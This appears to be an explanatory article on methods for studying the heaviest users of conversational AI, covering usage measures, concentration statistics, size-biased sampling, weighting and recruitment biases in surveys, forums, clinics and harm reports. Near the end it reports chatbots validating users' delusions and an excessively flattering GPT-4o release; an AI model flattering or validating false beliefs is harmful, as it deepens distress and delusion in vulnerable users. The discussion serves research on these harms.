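# Methods for studying the heaviest users of conversational AI

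## Who counts as a heavy user, and how use is measured

Conversational AI is software that replies to people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. ChatGPT is the best-known example; others include Claude, Gemini and the role-playing characters on Character.AI. Most people use these systems lightly, but a small group spends hours a day with them, writing code, reworking stories or talking about their troubles. Researchers have started to study that group on its own because they expect the effects of chatbots on people, good or bad, to be easiest to see there.

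The heaviest users are the people at the top of a stated measure of use over a stated period, for example the top 1% by minutes per month. The label does not imply harm. Problematic use is use accompanied by loss of control, distress or impaired daily life, whatever its amount. A programmer who spends nine hours a day with a coding assistant may be among the heaviest users and have no problem. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for forty minutes every night and can't stop may have a problem despite far less use.

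### What averages hide

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. One per cent of that is 12 million people, and an average gives almost no information about them. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT by mid-2025, and they sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. That works out at about 25 messages per person per week, but the average would be the same whether everybody sent about 25 or a few million people sent thousands each while most sent a handful.

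A share of conversations can be correct and still mislead readers who take it for a share of people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analyzed 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat and found that 34% involved generating fiction. The Allen Institute for AI built this public collection by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Just 2% of the people who generated fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and keeping only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share to 7.1%.

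### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have five main ways to study heavy use. They can read chat logs, which are the provider's stored records of a person's conversations and when they took place. They can analyze usage metadata, which gives counts, times and durations without the text. They can also conduct surveys or interviews, or run experiments that randomly assign who uses a service. Logs record exactly what a person typed but almost nothing about the rest of their life. Surveys and interviews can cover the rest, but they depend on memory, which is unreliable for this purpose. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared donated chat histories with what the donors had first said they used chatbots for. It identified "oracle" uses, such as having the model decide a subjective personal question. When an oracle use was among a person's three most common in the logs, that person had ranked it in the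 bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. These figures concern kinds of use, not time spent. People may estimate their time more accurately, but they are unlikely to estimate it well.

All five methods are open to selection bias, the error that arises when the people studied differ systematically from those the study is about. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users and found that WildChat heavily over-represents very active, proficient users. The bias is less obvious in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash that included only new users who filled in a questionnaire at the start and another in week 4. People who tried the app twice and gave up presumably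 seldom completed the second questionnaire, which would help explain why the median participant used the app on 19 of the first 28 days.

A survey may attract slightly fewer AI enthusiasts if its invitation doesn't mention AI. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, which surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 about AI and mental health support. The respondents still came from a commercial online panel, and Ueda and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as national estimates.

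Before a study of people starts, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) normally weighs the risks to participants, but practice varies considerably. The board at Syracuse University judged the survey by Ueda and colleagues exempt from federal regulations. Respondents consented and knew to expect sensitive questions, but the survey asked about suicidal thoughts without including crisis resources. Gupta and colleagues did not seek approval because WildChat was already public.

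### Messages, minutes, days and years

Messages are the easiest to count because providers already store them, but they can range from a single word to a forty-page contract. Minutes seem closer to what people mean by heavy use. Active days (calendar days with any use) show how habitual a person's use is, while the number of conversations or sessions shows how many separate times they used the chatbot. Other measures are the share of a person's waking time spent using the chatbot, which is relevant to what other activities it displaces, and the months or years since regular use began.

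These measures overlap, but far from completely. In the Copilot data, Hicke and Tomlinson found that people active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool that lets hospital staff search and summarise patient records. The paper's heaviest group was the top fifth of 2,635 users by tasks per active day, with a median of 5 tasks against 2 for everyone else. Of the 527 people in that group, 64 had used the tool on only one day, which would place them at the bottom of a ranking by active days.

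The choice of measure also decides how far the top stands out from the rest. Van Swearingen and colleagues reported four measures for the same 1,284 people over the same four weeks:

| Use of Ash in the first 28 days | Mean | Median | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,121 | 510 | 2.2 |
| Minutes | 3,185 | 2,341 | 1.4 |
| Sessions | 46 | 36 | 1.3 |
| Active days | 17.7 | 19 | 0.9 |

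A few people with very high values raise the mean but not the median, so the last column gives a rough idea of how top-heavy each measure is. Some people are far ahead of the rest in messages, but nobody can be that far ahead in active days because the scale stops at 28.

The measures also differed in whether they predicted outcomes. After adjusting for where people started, active days, sessions and minutes each predicted slightly better life satisfaction, relationships and sleep at week 4, and more days out of the house, but the number of messages predicted none of these. The associations were tiny (each measure accounted for roughly 1% of the remaining variation), the study had no comparison group, and three of its four authors list an affiliation with the company Slingshot AI. Still, a team that had recorded only messages would have concluded that amount of use was unrelated to how people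 were functioning.

Researchers have not settled which measure best tracks dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be better signs than session length. Research on severe cases has instead looked at very long stretches of use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports of harm and defines intensive use as use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that last eight hours or more or run overnight. That definition fitted 42 reports (23%). It fitted 31% of second-hand reports but only 15% of those from users themselves. Perhaps relatives and friends notice long sessions that users don't mention, or perhaps they report only the most extreme cases. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was twelve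 months.

### How the counts go wrong

Measured usage time depends on when a study stops counting. Van Swearingen and colleagues capped each session at 120 minutes because people leave apps open. Even with the cap, sessions averaged about 69 minutes and 24 messages, or roughly one message every three minutes. People do pause to think, especially about painful things, but the average probably still includes some idle time.

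Without a cap, the results can be very strange. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gathered the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and reported an average conversation length of 16.6 hours. At that length, 461 conversations over 714 days would mean nearly eleven hours of use a day, from people who sent about four messages a day. Presumably the length was measured from the first message to the last, including weeks when nobody opened the conversation.

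Researchers also need a rule for where one session ends and the next begins. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used web browsing records from US desktop computers, which did not include what users typed. One ChatGPT conversation can trigger many page loads and background requests, so they first separated the user's actions from automatic activity. They then grouped repeated loads of the same conversation on the same computer into one session, and started a new session after a gap of more than an hour. A half-hour cutoff would have produced more sessions from the same behaviour.

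Message counts are less closely related to time spent in voice mode. A spoken conversation can run for an hour while the phone sits in a pocket, and the number of "messages" in it depends on how the software divides speech at pauses. The questionnaire in *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026) has separate items for text and voice, and respondents are instructed to leave out time when the program was only running in the background. That is sensible, but the time estimates depend on respondents' memory.

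An account does not always correspond to one person. A provider can measure use only on its own service, but in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 28.8% of 354 people who turned to chatbots for emotional support used more than one platform. A person who splits three hours a day among three companies may look like an ordinary user to each of them. Second accounts can hide heavy use in the same way. Sharing can make use look heavier than it is. The browsing panel that Shi and colleagues used follows households, so two teenagers and a parent on one computer could be counted as one very heavy user.

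WildChat required no accounts, so it identifies people only by a hashed IP address. One person may appear under several addresses, and a whole office may appear under one. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 people. Hicke and Tomlinson, worried about shared networks, removed every address with more than 161 conversations, along with those linked to too many countries, states or languages. This precaution is reasonable for a study of typical users, but it could exclude the very people a study of the heaviest users needs. The long-term heavy users whom Karnam and colleagues sampled from WildChat averaged 418 conversations each.

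Software that acts without supervision is a newer problem for measuring use. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge spikes in WildChat's later months to prompts with identical templates, evidently sent by scripts, and dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities. Such an agent may generate thousands of messages and hours of activity while its owner sleeps. The owner could then rank among the heaviest users in the world by number of messages, but near the bottom by waking time spent on the system. Researchers studying dependence need some way to separate a person's own turns from an agent's, while those studying productivity may care most about the agent's work.

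Surveys avoid some of this because people can report their use across every device and provider, but many surveys cap the highest answer. In the baseline survey of *Safety Nudges* (2026), the highest answer is "more than 20" messages per day. In *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, it is more than 6 hours a day, so someone at 7 hours and someone at 19 give the same answer. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users on Reddit, found people posting screenshots from screen-time trackers that attributed upwards of 19 hours a day to the app, though the app may have just been left open for some of that time.

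### Where to draw the line

A relative cut-off defines heavy users as a set share of people, such as the top decile (the heaviest tenth), however much they use the service. It's easy to apply and always yields a group of predictable size. But it labels some people heavy users even where nobody uses the service much, and if everyone's use doubles, the same people stay in the group. Heavy users identified this way on different services, such as a hospital search tool and a companion app, may have nothing in common except their rank.

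A fixed cut-off classifies people as heavy users if their use reaches a set amount. Ueda and colleagues asked people on how many days in a typical week they used AI tools to deal with mental health concerns, and for how long per day. Their "Heavy AI Use" category consisted of people who used the tools for this purpose daily, or on 5 to 6 days a week for at least 30 minutes a day, or on 3 to 4 days a week for at least an hour a day. Ninety-nine respondents, 5.5% of the sample, qualified.

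Because the amount is fixed, another team could repeat the survey next year and see whether the group has grown. But the definition counts daily use of any length, so someone who checks in for five minutes every morning is a heavy user, while someone who talks for three hours on each of two evenings a week isn't. Ueda and colleagues planned for this by also testing a definition based on frequency alone (at least 5 to 6 days a week) and one that required an hour or more a day on at least 3 to 4 days a week. The category also covers only mental health use, so it excludes a novelist who spends all day working on plot and dialogue with ChatGPT.

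Fixed cut-offs also work poorly across different services. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. All 300 of their recruits met this threshold, but only 837 of 2.6 million WildChat users did (about 0.03%). When Karnam and colleagues compared their recruits with 300 of those 837 users, the two groups had similar numbers of conversations (138,000 and 125,000), but the recruits' conversations contained two and a half times as many exchanges in total.

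Papers often call people above such a cutoff "power users", but they define the term differently. In the hospital study, it means the top fifth by tasks per active day. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* applies it to the 95th percentile of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, ranked by how much of the model's "thinking capabilities" they use. OpenAI has also used the term for one cohort in a study of emotional engagement. Readers therefore need to know the measure, the period and the cutoff to interpret a percentage for "power users".

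### Measuring concentration

To measure how much of all use comes from the group a cut-off selects, researchers borrow tools from the study of income, such as the Lorenz curve. With people ordered from the lightest user to the heaviest, the curve L(p) is the share of all use that comes from the lightest fraction p of people. If everyone used the service equally, the lightest half would account for half of use and the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the use, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

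Two summaries come straight from the curve. A top share is the part that belongs to the heaviest users: for the top 1% it is 1 − L(0.99). The Gini coefficient compresses the whole curve into one number, twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, or equivalently

G = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve).

It is 0 when everyone uses the same amount and approaches 1 when one person accounts for nearly everything.

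Take a population of 1,000 people over a 30-day month. The numbers are invented.

| People | Conversations each | Total | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 1,800 | 21% |
| 90 | 20 | 1,800 | 21% |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 8.6 on average | 8,600 | 100% |

The top 1%, ten people, hold 58% of the conversations, and the top 10% hold 79%. The mean is 8.6 conversations per person, but nobody has close to that many, and the median is 2. The Lorenz curve used to calculate the Gini coefficient (G) rises from zero to 0.209 at the 90% mark, 0.419 at 99% and 1 at 100%. The areas under those three stretches are about 0.094, 0.028 and 0.007, which add up to 0.130, so G is 1 − 2(0.130), or about 0.74.

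Counting active days instead of conversations makes the same people's use look much less concentrated, even though their behavior is unchanged. If the lighter users had each conversation on a separate day and the ten heaviest users were active on all 30 days, the top ten would account for 300 of 3,900 active days. Their share would drop from 58% to 8%, and the Gini coefficient from 0.74 to 0.44.

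Who is counted in the population also affects the Gini. Adding 1,000 people who have accounts but held no conversations that month raises it from 0.74 to 0.87. The top 1% share barely changes, from 58% to 60%, although the top 1% is now twenty people. This is one reason to report a top share alongside the Gini.

Real figures can be more extreme than the invented ones. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) found a Gini of 0.941 for recordings that 6,654 volunteers contributed to a public collection of spoken Pashto. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that the Gini for comments on Reddit rises with the number of users in a community, though more slowly in the very largest communities. If a giant chatbot service has a higher Gini than a small one, the difference might therefore reflect the number of users more than anything about the product.

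### Concentrated use and concentrated outcomes

The case for measuring heavy use rests on the claim that the benefits and harms of conversational AI are concentrated among its heaviest users. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* argues that these users apply the most advanced capabilities to a wider range of tasks and so can produce more economically valuable work. Its evidence is that they use seven times as much computing power as the typical user. But computing power, which OpenAI sells, is an input, and the value of the work produced has to be measured separately.

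Heavy use isn't a measure of harm. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found that most users who were self-conscious about their hours on Character.AI saw them as a bad thing, but some who spoke of "addiction" to it didn't mind how many hours they spent. Nor does a concentration of hours or spending, as in gambling, where a small share of customers accounts for much of the money spent, show whether outcomes are also concentrated. To find that out, researchers have to measure directly who gets better or worse.

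Even if the heaviest users face a much higher risk, most of the harm may fall on other people. If a chatbot harmed 20% of the ten heaviest users in the invented group of 1,000 and 2% of everyone else (also made-up figures), the heaviest users would run ten times the risk. But only two of them would be harmed, compared with about twenty of the other 990.

Ueda and colleagues found something similar in their survey. Respondents who reported suicidal thoughts in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health support, after adjustment for other characteristics (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.0). The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether distress led to heavy use or the other way round. Only 99 respondents were heavy users, while 328 reported suicidal thoughts, so at least 229 of the 328 (70%) were not heavy users.

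## Finding the heaviest users: sampling records and recruiting volunteers

A chatbot provider can sort its accounts by usage to find its heaviest users. Outside researchers usually have to recruit volunteers, who are rarely typical. But even a provider with perfect records can study the wrong people if it samples those records carelessly.

### Drawing conversations instead of people

Providers often study a random sample of conversations because they store and label their data by conversation. Such a sample is representative of conversations but overrepresents heavy users. Someone who had 500 conversations last month is 250 times as likely to be picked on any one draw as someone who had 2. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling.

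A short calculation gives the size of the distortion. Let N be the number of conversations that a randomly chosen person holds, and P(N = n) the share of people who hold exactly n. Those people contribute n × P(N = n) conversations per head of population, out of a total of E[N] per head, where E[ ] means the average over people. If N* is the number held by the person behind a randomly drawn conversation, then

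P(N* = n) = n × P(N = n) / E[N].

Multiplying by n and adding up over all values of n gives the average:

E[N*] = E[N²] / E[N].

*Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) derives this as a case of a general rule. The same quantity equals the true mean plus the variance divided by the mean, so the bias disappears only if everyone holds the same number of conversations.

The invented population from the previous section had 900 people with 2 conversations each a month, 90 with 20 and 10 with 500, so its true mean is 8.6. The mean of the squares is 0.9 × 4 + 0.09 × 400 + 0.01 × 250,000, or 2,539.6, and dividing by 8.6 gives about 295. A researcher who drew conversations at random, looked up the person behind each one and averaged their monthly counts would conclude that the typical user holds about 295 conversations a month, about 34 times the true mean.

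### Weighting back to people

The remedy is to weight each drawn conversation by 1/N, where N is that person's total over the period of the draw. Someone with 500 conversations then counts for 1/250 as much on each appearance as someone with 2, which cancels out the greater chance of appearing. Here is what happens, on average, to 1,000 conversations drawn from a service with a million users in the same proportions as the invented population:

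| Conversations per person | Share of people | Conversations drawn | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 209 | 1/2 | 90% |
| 20 | 9% | 209 | 1/20 | 9% |
| 500 | 1% | 581 | 1/500 | 1% |

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 10% of the lightest users, 20% of the middle group and 60% of the heaviest turn to the chatbot for emotional support. The true share across all users is 11.4%. The unweighted sample gives an estimate of 41%, which weighting corrects to 11.4%.

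Weighting reduces precision. Nine-tenths of the weight now falls on the 209 conversations from the lightest users, and very little on the 581 from the heaviest. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 256, so estimates for the whole population from the 1,000 conversations are about as precise as estimates from 256 randomly chosen people. *On Set Size Distribution Estimation and the Characterization of Large Networks* (2012) makes the general point that the more the sizes vary, the harder it is to undo the bias. Weighting also can't include people who held no conversations in the period, and it needs a reliable N, which a dataset without accounts doesn't have.

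Size bias helps researchers who only want to reach the heaviest users, though. More than half of the drawn conversations come from the top 1% of users, and on a service this large, nearly all of them come from different people.

### Why a random sample of people isn't enough either

Drawing accounts at random removes the size bias but leaves very few heavy users to study. A sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten from the top 1%, though chance could make it anywhere from about 4 to 17. If three out of ten say they have lost control of their use, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide to be much use. Finding 250 people from the top 1% would take a sample of 25,000. A provider can easily count messages for that many accounts, but interviewing everyone in the sample would be impractical.

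Stratified sampling solves this. The researcher sorts accounts into groups (strata) by amount of use and draws a chosen number from each. With 250 people from the top 1%, a finding of 30% would have an interval of about 24% to 36%. To describe the whole population, the researcher multiplies each group's average by that group's true share of all users and adds up the results:

estimate = Σ W × ȳ,

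where W is a group's share of users and ȳ is the average among the people drawn from it. Drawing 250 from each of the three invented groups gives 750 people. By the same approximation as before, they are worth about 306 randomly chosen people for estimates about everyone. That is a modest price for 250 heavy users instead of seven or eight. But the weights are essential. Without them the top 1% would make up a third of the sample, and the estimate for emotional support would be 30% instead of 11.4%.

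### Twelve thousand Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson stratified their sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users by number of active days. A simple random sample would have consisted mostly of people who used it only a few times. They started from all conversations in the English-language interface between January and September 2024. Because the records didn't mark anyone's first conversation, they dropped everybody who had used Copilot before April and assumed that most of the rest were new. They then drew about 250 people at each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or more active days. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations.

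They classed people active on 1–10 days as low-activity, 11–25 days as middle and 26 or more as high. With 250 people at each level, about half of the sample falls in the high group, but 26 days in six months is only one day a week. The design works well for studying regular users but gives little information about people who spend whole days with a chatbot. It also excluded anyone who had used Copilot before April, which may have removed some of the most committed users. A person's start date affects their group, since someone who joined in September could reach the high group only by using Copilot almost every day.

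High-activity users wrote longer sentences than low-activity users and did more professional and creative work. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations in the low group and 8.9% in the high group. Creative writing made up 3.5% and 6.4%, and travel 3.2% and 1.2%. These figures are averages over the people in each group, so someone active on ten days counts as much as someone active on one. People active on only one day are far more common, so the real low-activity population probably differs somewhat from the reported average.

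People who went on to become frequent users already stood out in their early conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson tested whether people become sophisticated users through practice by dividing each person's active days into quarters and comparing the first with the last. The complexity of people's messages rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%, while the number of different tasks and topics they tried fell by about 10–30%. Differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as these changes within individuals.

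The service as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did. To measure the overall change, Hicke and Tomlinson used a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day, in which simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49%. Most of the change came from new users with different habits, but someone who saw only that sample might have concluded that existing users were learning to ask for harder things.

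This matters for almost every comparison of heavy and light users. If the two groups differed from the start, a difference in their well-being or productivity may have existed then too. The averages could still hide some real change, since individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

### Do active users get more out of it?

The same study offers some evidence of benefits. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether the chatbot had completed each user's main task. The high-activity group had higher completion rates than the low-activity group for nearly every kind of task, by 19 percentage points for summarizing and 15 for translating or converting. It did slightly worse only at getting to a particular website.

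The labels were unreliable. The two authors independently checked 300 conversations from WildChat, the public collection, and agreed with each other on only 62%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. The model agreed with one author on 52% of conversations (kappa 0.29) and with the other on 39% (kappa 0.12).

Those figures slightly understate the agreement, because the 300 conversations were split equally among those the model had labelled completed, partly completed and not completed, whereas most conversations in the full data were completed. Reweighting the sample to match the full data raised the estimated agreement to 72% and 81%. The labels are still a weak basis for conclusions about failures, which are rare.

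Many disagreements concerned conversations with no task, such as one in which the user just said "Hi", so Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion as a sign of how concrete the request was. Frequent users may make more concrete requests. The label doesn't show whether an answer was correct or saved time. People who got good answers early also had more reason to come back.

### What WildChat's users are like

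The comparison with WildChat used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the mix of tasks, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's low-activity users and 0.26 from its high-activity users. For topics, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. So WildChat resembles Copilot's most active users more than its least active ones, but it doesn't closely match either. Even WildChat's low-activity users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing. WildChat offered its free access through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which probably explains much of the mismatch.

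WildChat is much better evidence of what people did than of how often they did it. After cleaning, the dataset held 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million internet addresses. The average was only 1.4 per address, partly because one person can appear under several addresses. The filter for shared networks had removed just 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of all addresses, but these held 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of all conversations. Repeated templates made up 39% of the full collection. WildChat is useful for seeing what proficient users do, but unsuitable for estimating how common they are.

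### Pop-up surveys

A pop-up survey inside the product is the quickest way to ask users about things the logs don't record. OpenAI used one in its study of emotional engagement.

Recruiting through pop-ups reintroduces size bias, because people who use a chatbot more are more likely to see the invitation. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) describes a similar bias offline, where interviewers who stop shoppers in a mall mostly meet the ones who stay longest. If a chatbot shows an invitation in one conversation out of 100, a person with N conversations has a 1 − 0.99^N chance of seeing it at least once. That is 2% for someone with 2 conversations, 18% for someone with 20 and 99% for someone with 500. In the invented population, the top 1% would make up 22% of the people invited.

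A sample recruited during visits will include few people who rarely visit and none who have quit. Estimates of average use will therefore be too high, as will estimates of anything that tends to accompany heavy use. A provider can avoid much of this bias by first drawing a sample of accounts, then inviting each person once, at their next visit, over a period long enough for occasional users to return.

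Most people who see an invitation ignore it. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes a LinkedIn survey with a response rate of about 0.6%. If r is the response rate, then

respondents' average − true average = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average).

At a response rate of 0.6%, the error is 99.4% of any difference between people who respond and people who don't. At LinkedIn, people actively looking for jobs were more likely to respond, and their answers differed a lot from other members'. Surveys of chatbot users could overestimate or underestimate distress, because people in trouble may welcome a chance to talk about it, or may close the survey window and return to their conversation.

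### Paid panels and broad surveys

Researchers usually recruit from commercial survey panels when they want people who don't all use the same product. Panel members take surveys for money, so they spend time online and are comfortable with software. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 500 workers on the research platform Prolific how often they used ChatGPT. In September 2026, 63% said they used it at least weekly and 32% at least daily.

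Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found a much lower figure in a much broader sample. They surveyed 20,847 adults from all 50 states in April and May 2025. Of these, 10.3% said they used AI at least daily, and 54% had never used it. Part of the gap reflects the extra sixteen months of adoption before the Prolific survey, which also covered Britain and Canada. Prolific's workers were probably also keener on AI to begin with.

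Participants in the larger study signed up for a general opinion survey, not one about AI. Quotas balanced them by age, gender, race and ethnicity within each state, and weights brought the sample closer to the national population. But they came from opt-in panels, so there is no response rate. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. Perlis and colleagues say the results are equally consistent with AI use worsening depression, depression leading to more AI use, or neither.

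More basically, the survey can't separate the heaviest users from other people who use AI several times a day. Use was self-reported, and the highest answer was "multiple times a day", which 5.3% of respondents chose. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The smaller difference in the second group therefore doesn't show that risk levels off among the heaviest users.

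Paid panels miss people who are too busy, too well paid or too unwell to fill in questionnaires for small sums, and usually anyone under 18. They probably overstate how common regular use is. Their error for the heaviest users is harder to guess, because someone who spends every free hour with a companion chatbot has little time left for surveys.

Another problem with recruiting heavy users from panels is that some of them get a chatbot to answer for them. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 research tasks that the same people had submitted on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A one-standard-deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds of assistance. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT had supplied content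 for a subjective or personal answer.

The wording of the invitation also matters. In *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) invited 6,745 members of a British panel to a survey and randomly varied how they described it. Half of the invitations mentioned betting, lotteries and games, and half mentioned health, wellbeing and recreation. The response rate was 41% for both, but reported gambling was 4 percentage points higher in the group whose invitation mentioned it. A survey advertised as about AI companions will probably attract too many people who have them, and researchers won't be able to detect this from the response rate.

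### Companion forums

Online forums are the easiest place to find people with intense attachments to chatbots. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) reports that most research on companion chatbots uses small convenience samples or self-selected current users.

Recruiting through forums raises estimates of use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recruited mainly through technology communities on Reddit, and 79.5% of its respondents used AI chat every day. Forums also miss people who keep their use private, which is a serious loss. Someone too ashamed to mention a chatbot to friends may also be too ashamed to post about it. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which recruited from Reddit communities about AI companionship, lists private users among those it may have missed, along with casual users and people outside the English-speaking world.

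Forum posts can understate or overstate harm, depending on the forum. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Emotional dependence or addiction came up in 9.5% of the posts, and 71% mentioned no harm. But members may be reluctant to complain in a community that celebrates these relationships, and those who come to regret theirs may leave. A forum for people trying to quit would have the opposite bias. The percentages are also shares of posts, not people, so the most prolific posters have the most influence on them.

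Recruiting only current users creates a similar problem on any platform. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of them, about a quarter, had stopped using the app. Those who had interacted with chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. A new survey of current users would have missed all 108 and overrepresented intensive users. It would understate harm if people quit because the app was making them miserable, or benefit if they quit because they no longer needed it.

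### How a forum can create a link between use and distress

A biased sample can do worse than get a percentage wrong. It can produce a relationship that doesn't exist. Imagine 10,000 chatbot users, of whom 10% are heavy users and 20% are distressed, with no connection between the two. Now suppose there is a support forum for people worried about their chatbot use. It appeals most to people who are both heavy users and distressed:

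| Group | People | Chance of joining | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, distressed | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Heavy use, not distressed | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Lighter use, distressed | 1,800 | 2% | 36 |
| Lighter use, not distressed | 7,200 | 1% | 72 |

In the population, 20% of heavy users and 20% of lighter users are distressed. In the forum, the figures are 71% (40 of 56) and 33% (36 of 108). Even if every forum member answered a survey honestly, a researcher would find distress more than twice as common among heavy users, and recruiting more members wouldn't remove the difference.

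The false link can also run the other way. Suppose a general forum attracts 10% of people who are heavy users, distressed or both, and 1% of everyone else. Then 20 of its 100 heavy users are distressed, compared with 180 of its 252 lighter users. Distress brought most of the lighter users there, so heavy use looks protective. Unless researchers know why people joined, they can't tell which of these errors they are making.

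### Clinics

Clinics, unlike forums, can supply a professional's record of what happened to a patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric records in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients.

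Dividing one number by the other gives about 7 in 10,000, but this isn't the rate of harm among chatbot users, or even among psychiatric patients, because a case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and someone wrote it down. In Healthcare in Europe, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, calls the identified cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in such entries to growing awareness among staff. The count is therefore probably too low for these patients, and their experiences are probably more severe than those of users in general. The records also miss people who never sought treatment and almost everyone who uses chatbots heavily and is doing fine.

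### What 185 reports of harm can show

An open call for reports can find severe cases quickly, before any surveillance system exists. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* drew on a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots and their families. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the form collected 137 accounts from people describing their own experience and 100 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Researchers at King's College London kept 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts after removing duplicates and reports with too little detail.

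Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report. They judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 (55%) and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Raters agreed only moderately about delusions (kappa 0.52), which is understandable because they had only short written accounts and couldn't examine anybody.

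None of these percentages is a rate among users. Nobody knows what fraction of cases get reported, so the 185 reports could represent several hundred cases worldwide or several hundred thousand. The 55% describes people who found a support group's form and chose to fill it in, so it does not measure the share of heavy users who develop delusions.

The reports also cannot show that intensive use raises the risk. Intensive use appeared in 42 of them, but interpreting that number requires knowing how common such use is among similar people who came to no harm, and the form collected no data on such a comparison group.

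First-hand and second-hand accounts also differed. Social isolation was 54 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts, and loss of insight (not recognizing that one is ill) was 38 points more common. People in the middle of a delusion often can't report it as one, so a study limited to first-hand accounts would miss much of what relatives see. But the form for relatives and friends had checkboxes for psychosis, delusions and isolation, which could have prompted some answers.

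The dates also need careful interpretation. In most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, it began between April and September 2025. OpenAI had released an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model that April and had also extended ChatGPT's memory across chats. Both changes are plausible causes of this cluster, but so are growth in the number of users and the timing of the form, which opened in August, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's memories.

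The collection shows that people and their families attribute some very serious events to chatbots, and it records in useful detail how those events unfolded. The most common theme in reports with delusions was a belief that the AI was conscious (46%), and 16% involved supposed scientific discoveries. Researchers can turn details like these into survey questions or look for them in logs, and then measure how often they occur in a sample with a known denominator.

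### Can weighting repair a biased sample?

Weighting gives more influence to the kinds of people a sample has too few of, so it requires knowing the makeup of the population being studied. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 AI users, points out that weighting such a sample to match the general adult population would make it worse, because the weights would pull it toward the age and education of people who don't use AI. The makeup of the heaviest users is even harder to establish, since no census describes them. Only providers know how their heavy users compare with the rest.

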